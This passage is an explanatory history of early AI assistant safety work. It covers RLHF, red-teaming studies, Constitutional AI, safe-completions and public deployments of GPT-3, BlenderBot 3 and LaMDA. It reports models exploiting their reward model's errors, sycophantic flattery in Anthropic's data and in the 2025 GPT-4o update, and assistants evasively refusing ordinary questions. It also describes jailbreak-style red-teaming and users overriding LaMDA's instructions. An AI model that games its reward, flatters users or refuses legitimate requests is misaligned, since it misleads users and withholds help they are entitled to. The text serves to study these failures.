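Reward models became less accurate as answers improved, because their training data contained few very good answers. Bai and colleagues therefore trained the best assistant they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added these comparisons to the training data, and trained a new reward model and assistant. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. RLHF reduces the variety of a model's answers, so they kept several versions in use at once to collect a wider range of answers.

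Crowdworkers preferred the assistants trained this way, but those assistants had also learned from more data. To rule out the extra data as the explanation, the researchers trained two models on datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the first model, and the other was an even mixture of all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture, which is good evidence that fresh data helped.

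The experiment's weekly rounds added only helpfulness comparisons, so the reward model's harmlessness data still came almost entirely from the oldest and weakest assistant.

### Reward and distance from the starting model

Bai and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between each assistant and the model it started from. For much of the training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of this distance:

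$$\text{gain in reward} \approx k\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here *k* is a constant for a given training run. Doubling the gain requires four times the divergence. If a gain of 1 point requires a divergence of 10, a gain of 2 points requires 40 and a gain of 3 points requires 90.

The researchers' explanation is that most of RLHF makes only small changes to the model. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and can't fall below zero, so for a small change it grows with the square of the change. Nobody has yet trained the starting model to increase the reward, so the reward has no such minimum there and grows in direct proportion to the change. The reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence.

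This could let developers estimate how far a model must move to reach a given score. The researchers also conjectured, but did not test, that the square-root pattern may mark the stage at which RLHF only selects among behaviours the model already has, before it starts to teach new ones.

The formula predicts the reward model's score, which can rise without the answers getting better. To check for this, the researchers split their data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one to train the assistant and the other only to evaluate it. Their scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores were higher. The assistant had begun to exploit errors specific to the reward model it was training against. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

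Anthropic's KL penalty did little to prevent this. The researchers multiplied the divergence by only 0.001, and the divergence was usually below 100, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 off the score. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### Large models gained ability and small ones lost it

RLHF made Anthropic's small models worse at standard language tests, which covered academic knowledge, common sense and story completion. It made the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better at all of the tests except TriviaQA when the prompt contained no worked examples. With worked examples, these larger models did about as well as they had before RLHF.

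The result for programming is more surprising, since the crowdworkers' conversations contained hardly any code. When Bai and colleagues applied the usual RLHF to models already fine-tuned on Python code, the large models solved more problems on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The researchers suggest that these models had become better at following instructions in general. The gain was modest, and giving the original model a suitable prompt worked slightly better.

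OpenAI needed its pretraining mix to protect InstructGPT's scores, but Anthropic used nothing similar. On HellaSwag, which both companies used, InstructGPT without the mix did worse than GPT-3, while Anthropic's large models improved. InstructGPT was the bigger model, so size can't explain the difference. The companies' data, training and test formats all differed, and neither paper can show which of these was responsible. Anthropic collected nearly all its human judgements on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made the judgements less suitable for training small models.

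### Why the assistant became evasive

Earlier in the project, many of the RLHF models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The finished assistant still sometimes evaded questions. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on beauty.

Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the harmlessness data. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is completely harmless, and to use it correctly, a model only has to recognise that a request looks dangerous. Being helpful is much harder to learn, so the assistant reached very high harmlessness scores while its helpfulness still had room to improve.

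The instruction to pick the more harmful reply also limited what the reward model could learn. Suppose a user asks how to hack the neighbour's wifi, and the model offers two replies, one giving directions and one simply refusing. The worker picks the directions as more harmful, and the reward model learns that the refusal is better. The conversation continues from the directions, so the next pair of replies is likely to be bad too. The researchers wanted the assistant to be a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why the hacking is wrong or persuade the user to drop the idea. The data rarely contains such replies, so the reward model gets little training to score them above a bare refusal.

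Anthropic's researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training, and advised other developers to have workers choose the *best* reply to a harmful request. *Constitutional AI* later reported that Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness, and that after one objectionable question the assistant could keep dodging for the rest of the conversation.

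Facebook's researchers had deliberately made their chatbots change the subject, which is tolerable in a program meant for small talk. Evasion is a bigger problem in a general assistant, whose users may have good reasons to ask about medicine, crime or politics.

### How well each kind of model resisted attack

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested four kinds of model at three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies, without knowing which model they were talking to. They rated their own success from 0 to 4. A reward model also scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers recorded the worst score in each conversation.

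| Kind of model | Attacks | Harmlessness score as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with one example conversation | 5,152 | Flat |
| Base model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless | 21,957 | Flat |
| Prompted model with reranking (the least harmful of 16 replies) | 3,981 | Flat, but the best at every size |
| RLHF | 7,871 | Improved, equalling reranking at 52 billion |

The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one. This surprised the researchers, because the same prompt had reduced toxicity in Askell and colleagues' tests. Those tests used a fixed list of sentence openings, whereas people change tactics when the model responds well. The result is one of the clearest signs from this period that a safety method can pass a standard test and still fail against a determined user.

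Reranking gave the best protection, but Ganguli and colleagues believe this was largely because the model evaded questions. Its harmlessness score is therefore weak evidence of whether people would want to use it.

The RLHF result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is limited. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the four kinds of model. The improvement appeared only in the reward model's scores, which the RLHF models had been trained to raise, so good scores were expected, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge. Bigger RLHF models may have been safer, or just better at producing responses that the reward model scored highly.

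The human ratings were unreliable too. When other people reviewed 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement on how far the attacks had succeeded was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them reused the same template with different words. The main results held when the researchers reanalysed the data to allow for the most prolific and most effective attackers.

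Across all the models, attackers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful, and even the best-protected models sometimes gave very harmful replies. Attackers did relatively well at getting help with lying, cheating and other non-violent misconduct, perhaps because such requests are subtler than demands for hate speech. The most dangerous requests were the hardest to judge, since crowdworkers usually can't tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had learned to program. Anthropic's staff also found successful kinds of attack that are missing from the data.

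### Answers that please people and mislead them

Training on human judgements can also teach a model to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model exploits its judges' quirks instead of improving its answers.

For Anthropic's April 2022 data, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work, even though these are about the easiest falsehoods to catch.

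The reward model had the same weakness. It picked the better reply in 86% of a set of test comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written, but it was confidently wrong about three. In each, it chose a thorough, well-written answer containing misleading information over an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, about American presidential elections, it scored an answer with the wrong number of electors far above the other reply, which suggested a Google search. People had written both replies, and the reward model had trained only on replies written by models, which may explain the size of the error.

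RLHF did not make the assistants less truthful overall, and the large models improved on TruthfulQA. But Bai and colleagues warn that once errors become subtle enough, human raters stop penalising them. In one conversation, the assistant made small mistakes about the origin of the word "gaol" that most readers would miss without a reference book. The researchers concluded that human feedback was probably not the best way to train for honesty.

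Three years later, sycophancy became a problem in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

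The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies as a new source of reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem more simply to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the rest of the update, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

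OpenAI's checks before the launch had the same bias as its training. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, as they would if it flattered them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let problems of this kind block a launch even when the metrics were good.

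Unlike Anthropic's crowdworkers, GPT-4o's users were judging replies to their own questions, so they had even more reason to reward agreement. The GPT-4o case suggests that feedback from real users doesn't fix this weakness and may make it worse.

### Refusals with reasons: Constitutional AI

In December 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a two-stage method to address evasiveness. It replaces human judgements of harmlessness with a model's judgements, guided by 16 written principles. These principles were chosen more casually than Sparrow's rules.

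1. **Criticism and revision.** A model trained only to be helpful answers a provocative prompt. The software then asks it to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite the answer. It does this four times. A base model then trains on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The resulting model writes two answers to each provocative prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. A reward model trains on about 183,000 of these choices and about 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness. The assistant then trains against that reward model in the usual way.

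In the wifi example, the model's criticism was that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Its revised reply repeated these points and strongly advised the user against it. Unlike "I can't answer that", the reply gives the user a reason they can dispute.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, asking for a rewrite without criticism worked nearly as well, but the researchers kept the criticism step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

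Bai, Kadavath and colleagues report that the finished assistant was "virtually never evasive". Crowdworkers also found it more harmless than the assistant trained on human judgements of harm. That comparison favoured the new method, because the researchers now told workers to prefer a reply that explained itself over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the assistant trained on human judgements seemed to become less harmless late in its training, probably because it was growing more evasive. Its reward model was trained on judgements from workers who had no such instruction.

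The new assistant was therefore better at what Anthropic now wanted, but the experiment doesn't show that AI judgements are better than human ones. The researchers did not test whether human judgements collected under the new instructions would also have produced an assistant that explained its refusals.

With too much training, the assistant became harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior, it firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. Rewriting the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory replies seemed to help.

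The researchers also had to make the judging model less certain. When it reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave nearly every choice a probability close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant learned to give extreme replies. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

### Safe partial answers

Constitutional AI improved how an assistant refuses, but many requests deserve something between full help and a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to train GPT-5 to give such responses.

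OpenAI had been training its models to comply or refuse depending on whether they judged that the user meant harm. The researchers gave o3, an earlier model, a neutral version and a more suspicious-sounding version of the same technical question about setting off fireworks material from a distance. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the other, so a user could get the details by wording the question neutrally.

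The new method judges the answer instead. One reward model gives it a helpfulness score *h* and another a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

A refusal can earn a high helpfulness score if it explains itself and offers a useful alternative. With invented scores, four answers to a risky question might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
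|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and a safer alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer that slightly breaks the rules | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a seriously unsafe answer scores low however helpful it is. A bare refusal, which Anthropic's early data favoured, also scores very low. As the last row shows, a model can still gain by breaking the rules a little if the violation lowers the safety score only slightly, so the method depends on scoring safety strictly enough.

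OpenAI compared the new training with refusal training in two ways. A controlled experiment changed only the safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in much else. Outside reviewers, who did not have OpenAI's safety policy, judged the answers to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users about illicit behaviour:

| Models compared | Training | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
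|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

The controlled experiment, which is the better evidence, shows a large gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety, and the reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe. But in OpenAI's automated grading, the new model gave unsafe answers slightly more often to openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues say these extra failures were probably less serious.

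Their automated helpfulness scores are less informative. Any bare refusal scores 1 on the 1-to-4 scale, so a model that adds safety advice or alternatives to its refusals will almost certainly score higher. The human reviewers' preferences don't have this problem.

The user's intent still matters. Under OpenAI's policy, if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else. Other developers have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes the rest of the reply more constructive.

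### Why Anthropic kept its assistant private

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main assistant, in spring 2022 but did not release it that year. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company decided to use Claude for safety research rather than public deployment. It adds that Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in AI abilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating the most advanced ones. By March 2023 the company had begun to deploy Claude, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

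Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later gave a fuller account on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast. According to NDTV, he said the company worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he also called the decision "very commercially expensive".

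Both explanations come from Anthropic, and Amodei gave his more than three years after the decision, when a reputation for restraint was valuable to the company. But they are consistent with each other and with what happened. If the main worry was starting a race, Anthropic had much less reason to hold Claude back once ChatGPT had started one.

DeepMind had said it was not releasing Sparrow because of the model's biases and flaws. In these statements, Anthropic was concerned about how competitors would respond to Claude, and it did not say that Claude itself was too unsafe for the public to use.

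## What use outside the laboratory showed

Anthropic and DeepMind kept their assistants private, so the evidence from ordinary use before ChatGPT comes from OpenAI, Meta and Google. OpenAI sold developers access to its models, Meta put a chatbot on a public website, and Google let small groups of people try LaMDA on three narrow tasks. As far as the companies have disclosed, outsiders did not use a model trained with RLHF until 28 November 2022.

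### How OpenAI controlled access to its API

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 with the original GPT-3. Developers had to join a waitlist until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI gave anyone in a supported country immediate access on signing up. The company said progress with its safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021).

After developers signed up, OpenAI still reviewed their products before launch and monitored them for misuse afterwards. It also limited how much text customers could generate and how fast. Developers could run the model's output through a free content filter that, according to VentureBeat, was meant to detect potentially sensitive text.

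These safeguards cover different problems. A reviewer can reject a tool for writing fake product reviews, but can't know what people will type into an approved chatbot six months later. A filter can catch an abusive reply from that chatbot, but may miss a well-written fake review. Monitoring can reveal a pattern across thousands of requests, though usually only after some of the text has gone out.

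OpenAI prohibited nine kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. Some of these rules depend more on how people use a text than on its content. For example, a polite sales email becomes spam when someone sends it to a million strangers. OpenAI banned adult material partly because its system couldn't reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable material, and it intended to relax some bans as the filters improved.

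In November 2021, OpenAI counted "tens of thousands of developers" on its platform. That figure excludes the people who used the developers' products, and there may have been far more of them. OpenAI's main report on misuse, published in March 2022, gives no newer total.

### The misuse OpenAI had not expected

That report, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), says the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and for malware written with Codex, its programming model. It also found people using GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies, uses it had either not anticipated or not expected to be so common.

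OpenAI's early focus on disinformation led it to limit the length of the text its models could produce, because people in earlier propaganda campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot with longer outputs and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. By March 2022, OpenAI thought short posts that drew attention to misleading content might be the bigger danger, and length limits don't prevent such posts.

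OpenAI also found that existing safety tests often failed to reflect the misuse it saw. Some measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm under "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those customers wrote. They could also fail to measure whether a model obeyed a safety instruction in its prompt or produced erotic text, which OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse. These criticisms also apply to OpenAI's own work, because its researchers tested InstructGPT with Winogender's sentences about occupations and a general toxicity score.

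OpenAI built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and also used them to filter the training data of later models. It admitted that it had filtered toxic text from GPT-3's data less aggressively than it might have, because it first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project. It had also been slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

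"Hundreds" of actors is hard to interpret. Compared with tens of thousands of developers, it might be anywhere from a fraction of 1% to a few percent, but some of the actors may have been users of a developer's product, and nobody knows how many others OpenAI missed. The company said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. It also believed its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but gave no figures.

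The report is better evidence for monitoring than for safety training. OpenAI had made its FeedME models the default only five weeks before the report was published, so most of the two years it covers involved GPT-3 and the first instruction models. To show that the new training reduced misuse, OpenAI would have had to compare incidents per request before and after the change. The InstructGPT experiments give no reason to expect a large drop, since those models followed harmful instructions better than GPT-3 did.

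OpenAI wrote that there was "no silver bullet for responsible deployment", and it didn't present training as sufficient protection. In its recommendations for other developers, it listed learning from human feedback as one way to reduce unsafe behaviour, and advised documenting models' known weaknesses because prevention could not always eliminate harm.

OpenAI reported that developers "overwhelmingly" preferred the InstructGPT models to GPT-3. This is evidence that customers wanted models that stayed on task, but not that the models were safer.

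### How BlenderBot 3 worked

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Users had to accept that it was for research and entertainment and might say untrue or offensive things, and agree not to provoke it deliberately. There was no waitlist or review, so this release came closer than any other before ChatGPT to letting the general public talk to a large language model about anything.

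The public version was built on OPT-175B, Meta's 175-billion-parameter base model. Shuster and colleagues divided the work of replying into modules, all carried out by the same language model with different instructions:

1. It decides whether the user's message calls for an internet search and, if so, writes the query.
2. It picks out a useful piece of information from the search results.
3. It decides whether to consult its long-term memory, which holds notes about the user and about the bot's own invented personality.
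4. It writes a reply using whatever it has found.
5. It may write a new note for later.

If a user mentions a trip to Chicago, for example, the model might look up the weather there and retrieve a note from an earlier conversation that the user dislikes crowds. Errors can occur at any step, since a poor query or an unreliable web page can give bad information to the module that writes the reply.

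Meta trained BlenderBot 3 by supervised fine-tuning on many sets of conversations, without RLHF. Some of the sets were safety data, in which one speaker objects to a remark and the other responds civilly instead of getting defensive. Shuster and colleagues reported at launch that, before Meta added separate safeguards, the model was about as safe as BlenderBot 2 and safer than the base model.

A separate safety classifier and a keyword list provided a second layer of protection. If a reply looked unsafe, the software replaced it with a stock message or changed the subject, much as Facebook's earlier chatbots had done. The website showed the user when this happened. Meta accepted that this could make the bot less engaging.

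Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they could say whether the reply was off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam-like or bad in some other way, and explain in their own words. Meta planned to use this feedback to train later versions. It had developed ways to give less weight to suspicious feedback, because a hostile user could reward the bot for insults.

Meta's launch announcement also describes a method called Director, which requires each word to score well under both the model's usual word predictions and a classifier trained on feedback. Shuster and colleagues explain in their technical report that the released model did not yet use Director, though a reader of the announcement would probably assume that it did.

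### A low flag rate and bad headlines

Problems with BlenderBot 3 appeared within days of its release. Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, reported that it repeated stereotypes about Jewish people and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. It also claimed that Donald Trump was still president, according to Information Age.

On 8 August, Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called some of the replies "painful" to see but defended the public test as necessary for building better systems. According to Fortune (2022), she pointed out that Meta had warned at launch that the bot could still be rude or offensive. She also reported that Meta had collected 70,000 conversations and that a quarter of participants had given feedback. Of 260,000 replies, users had flagged 0.11% as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

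These numbers are compatible with the headlines. Even a rate as low as 0.11% gives 286 replies out of 260,000, and a reporter needs only one to write a story. Journalists and people on social media also pick the worst examples they can find.

Meta's figures also had no separate category for false statements. A user who was told that Trump was still president might have reported the reply as "nonsensical", shared a screenshot without reporting it, or believed it.

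The bigger problem is that most people don't report bad replies. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) later analysed 227,637 of the public conversations, held between launch and 17 November 2022. Users had flagged 0.10% of BlenderBot 3's replies as inappropriate, close to Pineau's figure. Three paid raters then judged each reply in a sample, and at least two of the three found 1.1% of the replies inappropriate, 11 times the rate users had flagged.

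The relation between the two rates is

$$f = qd + (1-q)e$$

Here *f* is the share of all replies that users flag, and *q* is the share that are actually inappropriate. Users flag a share *d* of the inappropriate replies and a share *e* of the others, either by mistake or to cause trouble. A low *f* can therefore mean that the chatbot rarely gives inappropriate replies or that users rarely flag them.

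The paid ratings allow an estimate of *d*. Raters thought that 46% of the replies users had flagged as inappropriate were good, so at most 54% were inappropriate. Those make up at most about 0.055% of all replies, while raters would have called 1.1% of all replies inappropriate. Users therefore flagged at most about 5% of the inappropriate replies under that label. This estimate assumes the raters were right, and people disagree about what is offensive.

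BlenderBot 3 wrote about 2.8 million replies in those conversations. If the raters' sample was representative, roughly 30,000 were inappropriate, or nearly 300 a day. A typical conversation contained 12 replies, so if the inappropriate ones had been spread evenly, about one conversation in eight would have included at least one of them.

### Who was talking to BlenderBot 3

The inappropriate replies were spread unevenly. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this definition, about a quarter of the conversations were adversarial. The researchers estimated that around 30% of participants were adversarial, even though these participants had all agreed not to provoke the bot.

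| | Ordinary conversations | Hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| People's messages that raters found inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot's replies that raters found inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Bot's replies that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.10% | 0.10% |

BlenderBot 3 wrote inappropriate messages considerably less often than the people talking to it. About three fifths of its inappropriate replies came in hostile conversations, which supports the researchers' view that users were often provoking it. But more than 11,000 came in ordinary conversations, so provocation doesn't explain all of them.

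The bottom row shows how misleading user reports can be. Raters found four times as many inappropriate replies in hostile conversations as in ordinary ones, but users flagged the same share of all replies in both. By the same calculation as before, users flagged at most about 9% of the inappropriate replies in ordinary conversations and about 2% in hostile ones. People who are trying to get a chatbot to say something offensive have little reason to report it when it does.

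The division between hostile and ordinary conversations is rough, because the researchers chose the 5% threshold somewhat arbitrarily and the classifier made mistakes. Some people with good intentions probably discussed subjects that the classifier flagged.

Publicity also changed who used the chatbot. Before the launch, Meta had recruited a small group of users through advertisements. Their conversations were much less hostile than later ones, set off the safety classifier less often and rarely turned to divisive politics or to Meta itself. After the press coverage, many people wanted to discuss those subjects, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. A small trial can therefore be a poor guide to what happens after a launch, even when its participants are ordinary members of the public.

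Shuster and colleagues had reported at launch that users flagged 0.16% of replies as rude or inappropriate, presumably in this earlier trial. After the launch, the rate fell to 0.11% even though the conversations had become more hostile, so anyone relying on the flag rate alone would have concluded that things were improving.

Meta's researchers also suspected that BlenderBot's plain chat page encouraged people to test the bot instead of talking with it. They had seen much better behaviour from players of LIGHT, a text-based game where people played a character and received a score for doing it well.

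### What Meta learned from the hostile users

BlenderBot 3's safety classifier did badly on the chatbot's public conversations. Xu and colleagues measured it with an F1 score, which reaches 100 only if a classifier catches every unsafe message and raises no false alarms. The classifier scored between 80 and 94 on four existing datasets, but only 51 on the public conversations. After the researchers retrained it with examples from those conversations, it scored 98.

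The gap makes the classifier look worse than it was. The classifier had already screened BlenderBot 3's replies, so the unsafe ones that reached users were those it had missed. Testing it on those replies shows which failures remained, but not how many others it had prevented. The retrained classifier's improvement is still encouraging, because the new examples let it detect failures that the old data had not covered. However, its score on one of the older datasets, a collection of hostile messages from crowdworkers, fell from 86 to 79.

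Users' ratings produced a less accurate reward model than paid raters' judgements did, despite being about four times as numerous. The researchers trained one model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users, and another on 22,928 judgements by paid raters. The first predicted whether a message was good with 80.7% accuracy, and the second with 88.8%. Removing users whose feedback looked unreliable raised the first figure only to 82.0%. The test favoured the paid ratings, since other paid raters had supplied the correct answers, but it suggests that free feedback from the public is a poor substitute when a developer wants careful judgements.

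Xu and colleagues used this work to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. They trained it to imitate good replies and used a method called Cringe loss to make bad ones less likely. For each word in a bad reply, this method trains the model to favour another word it might plausibly have used instead.

Simply scoring replies as good or bad didn't make the model safer. The researchers tried several additions on a 3-billion-parameter version, which was cheaper to train:

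| Training | Replies rated good by the reward model | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| Learning from good and bad replies | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Adding one stock reply to unsafe conversations | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Adding varied stock replies | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| Adding varied stock replies, and discouraging them in safe conversations | 90.4% | 99.6% |

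In the second row, the model became more enjoyable to talk to but slightly less safe. The researchers offer two explanations: the reward model scored replies on many things besides safety, and some of the replies it approved may have been unsafe.

Meta's researchers first trained the model to give a single stock reply, asking to talk about something else. This made it almost perfectly safe but nearly useless, because it gave the reply even when nothing was wrong. Anthropic had already run into a similar problem when crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers. Meta's researchers solved most of theirs by having the stock reply name the sensitive subject, so that the model could connect the reply with what the user had said. They then added examples of the same replies in harmless conversations, marked as mistakes, so that the model would also learn when not to change the subject.

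The safety scores in the table are probably too high. The researchers used the same retrained classifier to choose the unsafe training examples and to grade the results, so the model was trained to produce responses that this classifier would rate as safe. A person might also find "Can we talk about something else?" safe but irritating when it is repeated.

For the 175-billion-parameter model, human raters judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good and 0.4% inappropriate, compared with 85.3% and 1.3% for BlenderBot 3. The researchers used only safe conversations for this test, so the results don't measure how the model would respond to hostile users. Members of the public also flagged fewer of the new version's replies as inappropriate, 0.07% compared with 0.15%, but those figures come from 957 conversations, and the difference is perhaps five replies.

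### LaMDA on three narrow tasks

Google gave outsiders far less freedom. At its developer conference in May 2022, chief executive Pichai (2022) announced AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out LaMDA 2, a newer version of the model. Thousands of employees had already tested LaMDA, and Pichai said this had reduced inaccurate and offensive replies, but he did not say by how much.

Google first planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers to try its AI Test Kitchen app, Quartz reported. By 25 August, members of the public could request access, and the company began admitting small groups in the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Google later opened registration in other countries, including New Zealand in October.

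The app offered three demonstrations. In "Imagine It", the user named a place and LaMDA described it. In "List It", the user gave a goal and LaMDA broke it into smaller tasks. In "Talk About It", the user could have an open-ended conversation, but only about dogs. A reporter for Gizmodo Australia found the dog conversation lively, but in "Imagine It" could type only one prompt and then had to choose from prompts that LaMDA supplied.

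These limits were themselves a safeguard, because a person who can only name a place has few ways to ask for medical advice or start an argument about politics. The dog demonstration was a harder test, because the user could type anything and LaMDA had to bring the conversation back to dogs. A user's text could override a developer's instructions in systems like these, and Willison (2022) described how easily users could get LaMDA to discuss other subjects.

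Before the release, Google had product experts try to make LaMDA fail. They found harmful replies, many of them subtle, that earlier testing had missed, according to Google's announcement for New Zealand (Google, 2022). LaMDA could stereotype people by gender or cultural background. It also sometimes failed to respond to messages containing certain terms, because it had trouble telling harmless uses from hostile ones. Making a model more cautious about such terms could easily reduce stereotyping while making it fail to respond more often.

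Google responded by adding several layers of protection to LaMDA's own safety training and screening. Software filtered out words and phrases that broke Google's rules on sexual, hateful, violent, dangerous or illegal content and on personal information, and other techniques kept conversations on topic. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. This gave Google a separate count of false statements, which Meta's published figures lacked. Google said it had minimised the risk but not eliminated it.

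Neither Pichai nor Google said how many people had used the app or how often they had reported a bad reply. Even if the app had never given a bad reply, that result would have been hard to apply to a general assistant, because Google had restricted the users, the subjects and the wording. The release gave Google outside feedback at little risk to the public, which seems to have been its purpose.

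### Galactica's three days

In mid-November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta released Galactica, a language model for science with much less safety training than BlenderBot 3. It was trained on research papers, textbooks and reference works. Meta put it on a public website and suggested using it to summarise research and write scientific articles. Users showed that it would write convincing articles full of false claims and invented references, and Meta took the demonstration down within three days.

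Galactica had not gone through anything like RLHF or LaMDA's training on safety ratings, but such training might not have kept it online. Although BlenderBot 3 stayed online despite its own bad headlines, Meta had offered it as a research chatbot for entertainment, with a warning that it could say untrue things. False remarks were embarrassing in that setting, but less serious than false references in a scientific article, which defeat the article's purpose.

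BlenderBot 3's safety classifier would not have helped much either, because it looked for offensive messages, and an invented paper on a respectable subject isn't offensive. WebGPT and GopherCite were more relevant precedents because they took their quotations from real pages.

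## Were ChatGPT's safety methods already proven in use?

Two weeks after Galactica came ChatGPT, which had over a million users in less than a week, according to AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022). In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that lessons from deploying earlier models had informed ChatGPT's safeguards. It included among them "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", which it credited to RLHF. A reader could easily conclude that earlier customers had already proved ChatGPT's safety methods. That argument needs four premises:

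1. OpenAI had published and tested ChatGPT's training methods.
2. Models trained with those methods were already in wide use.
3. That use tested their safety.
4. The results were good.

OpenAI never set the argument out like this, but some of its staff later gave a similar reason for going ahead with the release.

### Why the release seemed routine

For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who worked on the chatbot. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team had not considered ChatGPT a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in public use and was "already safe enough". Liam Fedus, a scientist, said OpenAI had started from the same language model as InstructGPT, added some conversational data and adjusted the training slightly. The team didn't want to oversell this as a big advance. John Schulman, who led the work, said standard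 benchmarks showed little difference in ability between the models.

Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT's launch, so nobody at the company was very excited about a chatbot based on a weaker model. Some 30 or 40 friends and family members had tried ChatGPT and basically liked it, but no one raved about it. Fedus remembered this private trial more warmly, as a sign that people might really enjoy the product.

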